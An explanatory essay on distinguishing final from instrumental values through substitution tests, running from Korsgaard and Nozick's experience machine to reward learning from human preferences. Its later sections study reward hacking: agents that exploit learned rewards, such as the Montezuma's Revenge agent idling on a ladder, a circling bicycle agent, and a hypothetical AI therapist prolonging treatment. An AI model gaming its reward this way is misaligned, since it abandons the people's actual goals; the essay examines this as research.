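# Telling final from instrumental human values by offering substitutes

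## Means, ends and the test of offering a substitute

People want some things for what those things bring about and others for their own sake. A patient who swallows a bitter medicine wants health, and would gladly skip the medicine if health came without it. The same patient may enjoy a friend's company with no further purpose in mind. Philosophers say that the medicine has instrumental value for the patient, as a means, and that the friendship has final value, as an end. Writers on artificial intelligence usually say "terminal" instead of "final". The two kinds of value are hard for other people to tell apart, and sometimes for the person who holds them, because people use the verb "want" for both. One way to distinguish them is a substitution test, which involves offering the person a functional substitute (something that delivers the same stated benefits by another route) and seeing whether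 they accept it.

The distinction between means and ends matters to anyone who acts on someone else's behalf. An assistant, human or artificial, that mistakes a means for an end will keep supplying it after it has stopped doing any good. The opposite mistake leads the assistant to replace something a person loves with a cheaper equivalent. Whether an AI system could avoid both mistakes by offering substitutes depends on what it could infer when a person accepts or refuses one.

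### An errand for chocolate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for work on the risks of advanced AI, opens his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) with an example about buying chocolate. You want chocolate, and the supermarket a mile down the road has some. You need to drive there, which means getting into the car, which requires your keys, so you put them in your pocket. Then you hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. All these steps immediately lose their purpose, so you take the keys out of your pocket and order a chocolate pizza by phone.

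When the shop no longer has the chocolate, the hungry person no longer wants to drive there, which shows that the drive was a means. Then the pizza arrives without a car, and nobody misses it. This second step is a substitution, and the person accepts it without noticing that there was a choice to make.

Yudkowsky's first attempt at a definition is that people desire instrumental values strictly on condition of their expected consequences, and terminal values without that condition. You want to give your sister penicillin because you expect it to cure her pneumonia; if you expected it to kill her, you would fight to keep it away from her. Yudkowsky at once finds a flaw in this. If saving your sister would also cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, you would not save her, and yet it seems wrong to conclude that her life was only ever a means to something else. The repair is a small model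 of a decision-maker, in which a utility function U gives a number to each outcome and a probability function P connects actions to outcomes. The expected utility of an action A is then

EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of U(O) × P(O | A).

Suppose the sister's survival counts as 1 and her death as 0. If she survives with probability 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, the two actions score 0.9 and 0.3, so penicillin is the better choice in the model. Terminal values are terms in U. Instrumental values come from P and aren't represented separately in the model. They are useful shortcuts wherever one state of the world regularly leads to another. If you come to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it loses its instrumental value, but U doesn't change.

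This already makes it hard to learn ends from choices, since every choice depends on U and P together. A person who turns down a substitute may have an end the tester did not suspect, or may doubt that the substitute works. The tester also can't just ask. Yudkowsky thinks people do not know their own values well and cannot "print out" the network that links them. He thinks dilemmas of the form "would you do X if Y?" often help, though the work is error-prone. A substitution test is a dilemma of this kind.

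### Final is not the same as intrinsic

Philosophers long contrasted instrumental value with "intrinsic" value, which mixes two distinctions. Christine Korsgaard separated them in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983, reprinted 1996). One is between ends and means, or final and instrumental goods. The other concerns where a thing's value comes from. Intrinsic value depends only on the thing's internal properties, while extrinsic value depends on its relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with being round, which is an internal property, and being loved, which is a relation.

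On the traditional view, the distinction between final and intrinsic value makes no practical difference, because valuing a thing for its own sake is the same as valuing it for what it is in itself. *A Distinction in Value Intrinsic and For Its Own Sake* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) sets out that view and the claim that now opposes it, that some final values are not intrinsic. A thing has extrinsic final value when it is valued for its own sake because of its history, maker, rarity or other relations. A typical example is a ring that belonged to one's grandmother.

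A tester who ignores this will misread results. An exact copy of the ring has all its internal properties but not its history. A photograph of the grandmother has almost none of the ring's properties but may bring back the same memories. Someone could refuse both, or accept the copy and refuse the photograph, and each response suggests something different about what that person values.

Rae Langton, in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, distinguishes the value a thing has from the way someone values it. The two can differ. Money has only instrumental value, but the miser values it for its own sake. The tattered teddy bear has no value, but the child loves it anyway. A substitution test can only show how someone values a thing. If a miser refuses to trade a hoard for everything it could buy, then money is an end for that miser, but the refusal doesn't show whether money deserves to be one.

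Langton also doubts that "end" and "means" cover every case. Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, but not because of any effect the ring has. *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen, 2022) accommodates such cases by widening the second category to "non-final" valuing, which includes causal means, parts and signs. The sugar in a cake is a part, and the canary that tells a miner the air is safe is a sign. Most of the argument about substitutes can use the narrower word "instrumental", provided one remembers that a thing can be neither a tool nor an end.

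### The inference and its premises

Older ways of finding ends rely on reflection. One can keep asking why something is good until the answer is "it just is", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the example of helping people in need. Or one can follow the philosopher G. E. Moore and imagine the thing existing "in absolute isolation", to see whether it would still seem good. Moore's method removes every relation, so it cannot find final value in a grandmother's ring, even if people value such rings for their own sake. Offering someone a substitute leaves the thing in its place in their life and only requires them to choose.

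Suppose a person wants X only for some benefit F, and a substitute S provides F just as well as X does and has no further drawbacks. Then the person has no reason to insist on X and should be willing to take S instead. So if the person refuses S, something besides F matters to them.

As logic this is sound, but it needs four premises, and each of them can fail in ordinary ways.

- **The tester has named F correctly.** People give short answers about why they want things. Someone who says that a weekly card game is "for the money" may also go for the gossip, and will turn down an equal sum paid by bank transfer.
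- **The person believes that S delivers F.** What counts is the person's own estimate. A new drug that is in fact equivalent to the old one is no substitute in the eyes of a patient who distrusts it.
- **Nothing else differs.** S must not bring side effects, obligations, paperwork or embarrassment that X lacks, and switching must itself be free.
- **Nothing distorts the choice.** Habit, fright, a misread question or a wish to please the questioner can all produce a refusal that has little to do with anybody's ends.

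A smaller problem is that someone who values X only as a means will be indifferent between X and S if the two are equally good, and may keep X because that takes no effort. A person who is willing to swap therefore may not do so. A tester can fix this by making S slightly better than X, for instance by adding a small payment, so that someone who cares only about F has a reason to switch, although this makes acceptances harder to interpret.

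### The mink coat and the parka

Korsgaard's 1983 article contains an early and clear use of the test, in a passage Tucker reproduces in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. Korsgaard asks whether a mink coat is valuable as a means or as an end, and observes that people who want mink coats are "not willing to exchange them for plastic parkas", even if the parkas give better protection against the weather. Here X is the mink, F is warmth, and S is a garment that supplies more of F than X does. The refusal shows that warmth is not all the buyers want. Korsgaard offers no survey of coat buyers and relies on readers to recognise such people, which seems fair in this case.

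Refusing the plastic parka does not by itself show that the coat is an end, because the buyer might want to look rich, and a parka would not help with that. A second offer could test this, using a garment as warm as the mink and as impressive at the opera. A buyer who accepts it wanted the mink as a means to warmth and standing. Korsgaard does not consider this second offer, and instead supports the stronger conclusion by noting that a person might put a mink coat on a list of things they have always wanted, next to adventure, travel or peace of mind. This is suggestive, but people also list things like new kitchens, which they may want only as means.

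*On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value* (Fletcher, 2008) quotes Korsgaard's conclusion that people value the coat partly "for its own sake", but only while certain conditions hold. Korsgaard adds that luxurious instruments in general, such as gorgeously enamelled frying pans, can be valued for their own sakes on condition that they are useful. Removing a thing's usefulness and watching whether the desire fades is therefore not a reliable way to identify means, though the chocolate story might suggest it. The owner of an enamelled pan may well lose interest once it has a hole in it, and still have loved it for its own sake while it worked. Offering a good plain pan while the enamelled one still works is a more informative test.

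Tucker objects that the coat cannot have final value, because any value it has depends on the value of something else, such as keeping out the cold. This is a claim about what is actually good as an end. Buyers may treat the coat as an end even if Tucker is right.

### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known substitution test in philosophy is a thought experiment. Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes a machine that would give you any experience you desired. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you actually floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out after each period to choose the next. While inside, you would not know you were in the machine.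 Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life.

Nozick's premises are meant to remove some reasons for refusing the machine. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out and look after them. The library deals with the worry that you might choose badly. Nozick argues that a few moments of distress before you go under are nothing against a lifetime of bliss. In a second version, in *The Examined Life* (1989), friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, an optional random device supplies uncertainty, and the question is explicitly whether to enter for the rest of your life rather than to try it out. This version also drops the two-year breaks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports a 2014 study by Weijers in which 9 per cent of those who declined the 1974 offer gave reasons such as that coming out every two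 years would be depressing. An objection to the breaks isn't evidence about whether experience is all that matters.

Most people decline, as Nozick expected. Nozick infers that we learn that something matters to us besides experience by imagining the machine "and then realizing that we would not use it". He suggests three things that might matter. We want to do certain things, not merely experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone in a tank is an "indeterminate blob". We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

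The machine is a more powerful test than the parka because it replaces a whole class of benefits at once. A parka replaces only one benefit of a coat, so a critic can always name another that it leaves out. If someone says they refuse the machine because they enjoy feeling connected to the real world, Nozick replies in the 1989 text that the machine can supply that feeling too. No benefit that is a matter of how life feels from the inside can explain the refusal, at least for someone who accepts the description of the machine. So the experiment does not need a correct list of the pleasures a person cares about, only the claim that everything on the list is a pleasure or some other experience.

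Nozick then offers further machines as substitutes, each built to supply what seemed to be missing when people refused the last one. A transformation machine would turn you into the sort of person you would like to be. Nozick thinks you still would not use it and then plug into the experience machine, so something matters beyond experience and character. A result machine would produce in the world any result you would have produced. All these machines disturb Nozick because of "their living of our lives for us", and he tentatively suggests that people want to live, actively and in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

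In 1989 Nozick went beyond what people value and claimed that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it". Philosophers have likewise used the experience machine mainly to argue against hedonism about well-being (the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person who lives it). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people caring about reality does not entail that everyone should. Defenders do better to argue that the best explanation of why people care about contact with reality is that it really is valuable. A system trying to learn what people value does not need that argument, only the inference from people's refusal to plug in to their valuing something beyond the experiences the machine offers.

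### Why yes and no are unequal evidence

A little arithmetic helps show why even that first step is less secure than it looks. Let d be the amount, in money, by which S beats X on the named benefit and price combined. Let r be the value to the person of everything else that favors keeping X. A person who weighs the two accepts S when d is greater than r and refuses it when d is less than r.

An acceptance therefore puts an upper limit on r, but the more generous the offer, the higher that limit. If someone parts with a family clock for a better clock and ten pounds, the old clock meant little to them beyond telling the time. If it took ten thousand pounds, the old clock may have meant a great deal to them, though less than the money. Nozick excludes one case of this, saying that the question is not whether the machine is better than "extremely dire alternatives", such as a life of torture.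 A person in constant agony who plugs in shows that relief matters more to them than whatever they give up, not that only experience matters to them.

A refusal sets a lower bound on r, but r is the sum of any further end, the bother of switching, fear, habit and doubt about whether S works. Doubt alone can produce a refusal. Someone who values F at £1,000 and gives S a 95 per cent chance of delivering it loses £50 on average by swapping, before any further end is counted. The greater the stakes, the smaller the doubt needed for a refusal, and in Nozick's case the stakes are every experience for the rest of one's life. Telling people that the machine works perfectly does not settle the matter, since they may not take it in. Weijers judged that 34 per cent of those who refused had disregarded some stipulation of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

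Nozick worries instead that acceptances may be distorted. In the 1989 text, he advises readers who say they would plug in to notice whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they later talked themselves round because their theory required it. This caution is reasonable, but he treats the first impulse as more trustworthy than the later answer, and an impulse to stay out of a tank may have several causes.

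Tenen raises a different objection, arguing that the test can mistake means for ends and ends for means even when people choose sensibly. The target is a later argument by Fletcher, who held that heirlooms are valuable for their own sakes because it is reasonable to refuse to exchange them for other things that would bring the same pleasure, comfort and memories. Fletcher's claim is that refusing is reasonable, not only that people do refuse. Tenen's counterexample is Candace, who, while moving house, loses a ring that her partner got from the partner's grandmother. Candace cares about the ring only because it gives her partner a sense of connection with the past, and nothing except that ring will do. She would therefore refuse every replacement, even though the ring is only a means for her.

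A defender of the test can correctly answer that no functional substitute exists in this case, so nobody has run the test. But this answer limits what the test can show. If F can be a benefit as narrow as "feeling connected to the grandmother through the very object she wore", a sceptic can explain almost any refusal by claiming that the person wanted X purely as a means to a benefit that only X can provide. Offering substitutes cannot distinguish this explanation from the claim that the person values X for its own sake, because the person would refuse every time on either account. Other kinds of evidence can count against the sceptic's explanation, such as whether the person still cares about the ring's survival when they will never see it again.

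Acceptance can also mislead, because people may accept a substitute for something they value as an end. Someone who enjoys a song on the radio for its own sake may not mind missing it if the station will play it again in a few minutes. A cyclist who loves a bicycle for its sleek design, apart from any races it helps win, may be content with another of the same model. In these cases the substitute is another instance of the same end, not a different means to a further one. Accepting it shows that the particular item is replaceable, but the kind of thing it belongs to may still be an end.

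Tenen would consider the person's reasons rather than the exchange itself. Someone values a thing non-finally if the only reasons they see for protecting it or seeking it out come from a desire that it contribute to something else. If they see some reasons of another kind, they value it at least partly for its own sake. This test classifies Candace and the cyclist correctly, but it requires knowing people's reasons. Those reasons can't be observed in people's choices, and if Yudkowsky is right, people often report them badly.

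Suppose someone understands the offer of a substitute that delivers the stated benefit, but turns it down. There are at least five possible interpretations. The most direct, and Nozick's own, is that the person has a further end, such as contact with reality, which the substitute leaves out. The second is that the person is attached to the status quo, and would have refused to give up the substitute if they had started with it. The third is that the original's value lies in its history, which no replacement can share however well it performs. The fourth is that the person is loyal to something valuable because it already exists, and is reasonable to keep it even when an equally good or slightly better replacement is available. The fifth is that the question was badly framed, because human motives do not divide cleanly into means and ends. The philosopher John Dewey held that an end in one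 context is a means in another.

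## Why an AI system cannot read people's ends from their choices alone

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a user called Alice whose AI assistant learns what she likes by watching what she chooses. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy them more, or she may dislike them but care about her health and believe they are good for it. The vegetables are an end in the first case and a means in the second. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if Alice enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats them only for her health.

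The healthier ice cream is a functional substitute, and the assistant could learn something from Alice's response to it. But the usual methods for teaching AI systems what people want don't involve offering substitutes. Developers collect choices among whatever options exist and have the system infer people's goals from those choices. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a standard method of this kind mistakes means for ends, and that collecting more choices does not help.

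### Reward and value

The argument uses two terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function r assigns each state of the world a number for how good it is to be in that state, apart from what it may lead to. The state's value V is that reward plus the reward someone in the state can expect to collect later if they act as well as possible. Reward therefore represents what a person wants as an end, and the difference between V and r is roughly what philosophers would call the state's instrumental value.

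Chess is a clear example because everyone knows that the end is to win. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives every winning position a reward of 1, every losing position −1 and every other position 0. A player whose queen is captured loses no reward at that moment but loses a great deal of value, since defeat is now likely. An observer who did not know the rules might watch a few hundred games and conclude that keeping the queen is one of the players' ends.

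### How a learner comes to credit the means

It is hard to write a reward function for tasks less clearly defined than chess, so developers often have a system learn one from people's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the now-standard version of this method. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game, and said which clip they preferred. The researchers trained a neural network to learn the reward function that best predicted these answers, while training the agent to maximise the predicted reward. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the tasks.

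To get from choices to rewards, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward inside each clip. If a clip h runs through the states s0, s1 and so on up to sT, then in a slightly simplified notation

P(h chosen over h′) = σ(R(h) − R(h′)), where R(h) = r(s0) + r(s1) + … + r(sT).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns the difference between two clips' totals into the probability that a clip is chosen. Two clips with equal totals each have a 50 per cent chance, and a clip whose total is 2 higher than the other's has an 88 per cent chance.

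What happens after the last frame plays no part in this formula, whereas people do think about what comes next. Van Roy gives the example of a robot on a grid that has to reach a treasure in one corner, with zero reward everywhere else. According to the formula, people should be indifferent between a clip in which the robot walks towards the treasure and one in which it walks away, as long as it arrives in neither. Almost anyone would prefer the first. Marklund and colleagues therefore describe people with a different formula, which Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, had proposed and which counts the last state at its value:

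P(h chosen over h′) = σ(G(h) − G(h′)), where G(h) = r(s0) + … + r(sT−1) + V(sT).

Suppose people choose by the second formula but the learner assumes they use the first. On the grid, the learner finds that people prefer squares near the treasure. Its formula can explain this only if those squares are rewarding in themselves.

Theorem 2 in the 2025 paper gives an exact version of this for clips one step long. It assumes that each comparison is between two steps from the same starting state, that the comparisons link all the states directly or through a chain, and that the learner has unlimited data and can assign any reward to each state. The learned reward, r̂, then equals V plus a constant.

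In the proof, both clips begin in s0, so its reward cancels. A person's choice then depends only on V(s1) − V(s1′), and the learner's prediction depends only on r̂(s1) − r̂(s1′). The probabilities match when these differences are equal, and the chain of comparisons extends the equality to every pair of states. So r̂ differs from V only by a constant. Adding a constant to all rewards does not change which behaviour is best, so the agent pursues V as if it were r.

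This learner predicts every choice with exactly the right probability, so a developer who tested it on new comparisons of the same kind would find nothing wrong. The proof also holds when people's estimates of V are inaccurate. If Alice wrongly believes that vegetables prevent colds, that belief raises the learned reward for vegetables. In the terms of Yudkowsky's model, the utilities U that the learner infers for her then depend partly on her probabilities P. Marklund and colleagues note that with longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value.

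There is some evidence that real people consider the future when they choose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares the summed-reward formula with one based on regret, using human preferences about a simulated delivery task. Regret is how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best available, which depends on what comes after. With small samples, the regret formula led to near-optimal behaviour more often. With larger samples, both formulas always did, though the regret formula still did slightly better in nearly every comparison. Using the wrong formula therefore made fairly little difference on that task, given enough data.

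### What a small error can cost

Marklund and colleagues constructed an example to show that an agent that earns reward in states people consider promising can go badly wrong. We therefore cannot assume from the delivery task that such an agent will follow the path a person would take, perhaps learning it faster.

Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it has probability e at each step of reaching the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. One more move leads to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M. The agent can stay in either of the first two states for as long as it likes, but from the terminal goal it always goes straight back to the common state.

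With M = 20 and e = 1/50, a round trip lasts 52 steps on average, with 50 waiting in the common state and one on each goal. The total reward is −1 + 20 = 19, or 19/52 per step, and no other behaviour does better. Suppose the learner makes one mistake and assigns the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1.

| Behaviour | True average reward per step | Average as the learner sees it |
|---|---|---|
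| Wait in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keep making the round trip | 19/52, about 0.37 | 21/52, about 0.40 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

The agent stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns −1 at every step, the worst possible result. A credit of 1 for the instrumental goal is enough to cause this, even though the terminal goal is worth 20, because the agent can collect the small credit at every step but the large one only once every 52 steps. Even a credit of 0.4 would have been enough.

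The values of the states show how easy it is to make an error of this size. The example runs forever, so a plain sum of future rewards could grow without limit. Marklund and colleagues therefore subtract the best achievable average reward, here 19/52, from the reward at each step before summing. If the common state has value 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.3 and the terminal goal about 19.6. Someone at the instrumental goal is one step away from a reward of 20, so people who look ahead will like it nearly as much as the terminal goal. The learner in Theorem 2 would credit it with the full 18.3.

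A learner might confuse the two only partly. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, after rescaling and adding a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV, with β greater than 0 and at most 1.

With M = 20 and e = 1/50, the agent gets stuck once β passes about 0.07. Theorem 1 generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and e small enough, the agent that maximises r̂ will earn a true reward of −1 per step. Because M and e are chosen after the degree of conflation, the theorem does not imply that slight conflation is ruinous in every version of the example. With the numbers above, a β of 0.05 does no harm. For complete conflation, Theorem 3 shows that the numbers hardly need to be extreme. When e is 1/50, an M of 1.03 is enough.

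Marklund and colleagues trace the damage to two properties of the environment. Some states have high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and others have high value and can be visited often but have reward well below average. Their example is an imagined AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer periods. A system that learned from therapists' choices between transcripts might credit each short abstention as a success in itself. Because a cured patient leaves and brings no further credit, the system could score highest on its own measure by asking for one-minute abstentions indefinitely.

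This is a hypothetical case, and the theorems do not cover it. Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example. The definition of conflation requires r̂ to be an exact weighted average of r and V, which Marklund and colleagues consider "likely to be too restrictive to hold in real settings". They expect anticipated reward to distort real learned rewards in less orderly ways, and leave a more general theorem to future work. The example proves that mistaking a means for an end can turn the best behaviour into the worst, but the paper has little data on how often that happens in practice.

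### A ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

The closest thing to a real case in the paper comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, one of the nine, the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. As Marklund and colleagues describe it, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward function rewarded being at the top of the ladder, where the agent could stay indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game and all further reward.

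The pattern fits the three-state example very well, but the cause may have been different. Van Roy's notes present the ladder as a result of misreading human choices. In most of their runs, however, Ibarz and colleagues used a program that chose whichever clip had scored more points, without looking ahead. The failures in Montezuma's Revenge apparently came from such a run, since they report picking the best of several runs and only one used human labels. They blame imprecise timing in the learned reward, which matched the game score well over long stretches but less well over the 25 steps of a single clip. Presumably the learner could not identify which moments in a successful clip had earned the points, and credited some that only led up to them. If so, a learner can reward a means even when the choices it learns from reflect only reward.

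The failure was also fixable. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward function and trained a new agent on it from scratch, predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. When annotators kept labelling during training, they could mark down the useless behaviour as soon as it became common, and no such failure persisted.

The runs with human labels are better evidence about people, but they get less attention. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout they still favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Hitting the ball and staying alive are sensible things to want in these games as means to an end.

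### Credit that has to be paid back

Engineers deliberately reward a means when training an agent, because an agent that gets some reward along the way learns faster than one that has to stumble on the final goal. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong in the way described above. Marklund and colleagues describe a 1998 bicycle simulation in which the agent earned reward for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination at varying distances and never arrived.

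Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward has if it comes one step later. An agent that enters a state with high potential gets a credit, and has to pay it back on leaving. Going round in circles therefore earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that such bonuses never change which behaviour is best, and that any other bonus may do so unless one knows more about the environment. (Rescaling all rewards by a positive factor is also safe.) Conflation is a bonus without repayment. In the three-state example, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects the conflated credit again at each step. With a potential in its place, and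 no discounting, staying put would add Φ − Φ = 0, and the agent would still face a reward of −1.

Shaping also creates a problem for anyone trying to learn a person's ends. Suppose Alice dislikes vegetables, so eating them has a reward of −1, while ice cream has a reward of 5. Good health has a reward of 10 and follows one step after the vegetables, but never after ordinary ice cream. γ is 0.9. If we then shape these rewards by giving the state of having just eaten vegetables a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0, eating the vegetables has a reward of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the step from there to good health has a reward of 10 − 10 = 0.

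| | Alice cares about health | Alice enjoys vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating vegetables | −1 | 8 |
| Reward for the good health that follows | 10 | 0 |
| Total for choosing vegetables | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8 |
| Total for choosing ice cream | 5 | 5 |

The shaped rewards in the right-hand column describe the other Alice, who loves vegetables and does not care about her health. Both Alices prefer vegetables by 8 to 5, so an assistant could not tell which one it had by watching her eat dinner, however long it watched. If the starting state had a potential too, both totals would shift by the same amount, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states in general form, and the gap would remain 3.

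Alice's lapses would not distinguish the two readings. Someone who usually picks the better option but sometimes slips shows how much she prefers it, which a perfect chooser does not. But the gap is 3 on both readings, so Alice would slip equally often on either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general result for noisy choosers of this kind, extending earlier proofs from finite sets of states and actions to much larger ones. If the starting conditions and the workings of the environment stay fixed, behaviour identifies rewards only up to potential-based shaping and changes that concern things the person never does. Those things include choosing a healthier ice cream that nobody sells, so Alice's behaviour cannot show what she would think of it.

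Another approach is to ask people to compare complete histories instead of short clips, so that they have no future left to anticipate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences between whole runs of behaviour to correct a reward function that a person has written by hand. In tests with simulated preferences, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. Comparing whole runs removes the mismatch behind Theorem 2, but a preference between whole runs is evidence about their totals, and Alice's evening and its consequences total 8 on either reading. The correction method has a similar ambiguity. When the handwritten function ranks two runs wrongly, one can raise the reward of the better run or lower that of the worse one, and the data don't show which is right.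 The method favours lowering, on the assumption that handwritten rewards are usually too high.

Putting the healthier ice cream on the menu would separate the two Alices, since it is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 to the one who cares about health and only 5 to the one who loves vegetables. But it would not rule out a third reward function, which gives 8 for eating vegetables, 0 for good health that follows vegetables, and 10 for good health that follows anything else. This is the health-minded Alice's reward function with the same potential applied everywhere, including to the new dessert, and it also makes the healthier ice cream worth 14. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, point out that potential-based shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged "under arbitrary transition dynamics", so no change to the menu could reveal the difference. An assistant that used the third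 function would serve Alice perfectly well but would be wrong about why she eats vegetables.

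## The view that refusal shows attachment to the status quo

Someone who refuses a substitute might have been just as unwilling to give it up if they had started with it. This would be status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current state of affairs. Several philosophers think this bias explains much of the resistance to Nozick's experience machine, and they have tried to show this by changing which option people start with.

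### How many people refuse the machine

Later surveys support Nozick's guess that most people would decline. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84 per cent) preferred reality when given Nozick's original offer. Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested a shorter version, which 71 per cent refused.

Weijers judged that 34 per cent of refusers, about 22 people, had disregarded a stipulation of the story. Excluding them leaves 44 refusals and 13 acceptances, so 77 per cent would still refuse. This correction is rough because it still counts anyone who accepted the machine through a misreading. Weijers attributed another 10 per cent of refusals to an overactive imagination, since these students wrote that the machine seemed scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is unfair,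 because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out of it.

Training in philosophy does not much help people keep to the rules of the story. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, which the encyclopedia also describes, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality gave reasons that ignored the rules or added something to the story, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," although readers are meant to set such duties aside. The philosophers' answers to different versions of the story were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople's.

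People are rarely aware of their bias towards the status quo, so it would not show up in their written reasons. Weijers accepts that the justifications students gave may not be what caused their choices. A better way to detect the bias is to change which option is the status quo and see whether people's choices change too.

### Starting inside the machine

Adam Kolber proposed such a reversal in 1994. He asked readers to imagine that they are already connected to an experience machine and to decide whether to get off. The choice is still between a more pleasant life in the machine and a less pleasant one in reality, so anyone who refuses to plug in because they value reality more than the extra pleasure should want to leave. Kolber thought many people would stay. If the same people would neither plug in nor unplug, their refusal of Nozick's machine is poor evidence that they prefer reality,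 since they seem to prefer whichever life they already have.

In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) turns this into a story called the Trip to Reality. You are at a weekend conference on the experience machine when someone tells you that you are in one. You swallow a blue pill and visit reality, which is much like the world you know but a little duller. Nearly all your friends and family turn out to be in machines or not to exist. Your father is there, but after a few conversations you realise he is not the man you know as Dad. A red pill will take you back and erase your memory of the visit. Weijers says that dramatically more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's, though he bases this on his impression from presenting the two stories, not on a count.

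Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, counted students' answers to a version of the experience machine thought experiment for his 2010 paper *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a stranger comes to your door. In the part of the speech reprinted in a blog post, *A response to experience machine* (2022), the stranger says that your whole life so far is the product of a computer program designed to give you pleasure, and that the unpleasant parts were there only to make later pleasures greater. But you were given someone else's place by mistake. You can now return to your real life or stay connected, and if you stay, the operators will erase your memory of the conversation.

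The versions differed in what students learned about the life waiting for them outside. Each had about 24 respondents.

| What students learned about their real life | Share who chose to return to it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| It is "not at all like" the life they have known | 41% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% (3 of 24) |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

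The prison result is the least informative of the four, because prison is the kind of dire alternative that Nozick had excluded. Writers often contrast it with the 84 per cent who refuse Nozick's machine. Weijers does too, but adds that nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from differences between the two groups of students.

The Monaco version is much better evidence for De Brigard's view. A rich artist's life there would be real and presumably very pleasant, so anyone who wanted reality or pleasure should leave the machine. But half the students stayed. De Brigard infers that they did not want to abandon their existing life, whether or not it was virtual.

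With 24 students, however, a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about 30 and 70. So the study can't distinguish the Monaco result from either of the neutral ones, and only the prison result clearly differs. The first neutral version is also a problem for the view that attachment to the status quo is the whole explanation. More than half of those students gave up everything they knew for a life they had been told nothing about except that it was real. Curiosity may have moved a few of them, but attachment to the status quo can't explain their choice.

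### Losses that count double

Weijers explains these refusals with a finding from behavioural economics, that people give losing something they have about twice the weight they give to gaining something equivalent. Suppose someone cares only about enjoyment, and their present life is worth 10 to them while a life in the machine would be worth 15. If losses count double, plugging in means a loss of 20 and a gain of 15, so they refuse. Now suppose the same person has always lived in a machine, with a life worth 10, and is offered a real life in Monaco worth 15. The loss and gain are the same as before, so they refuse again. A tester who made only the first offer might wrongly conclude that this person valued reality.

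The example shows that a person can refuse without having a further end. But this person would accept any machine worth more than 20, so doubled losses could account for the 84 per cent on their own only if most people valued a lifetime of bliss at less than twice the life they have now. That is possible, since people may find the bliss hard to imagine or not quite believe in it, but then doubt would explain some of the refusals.

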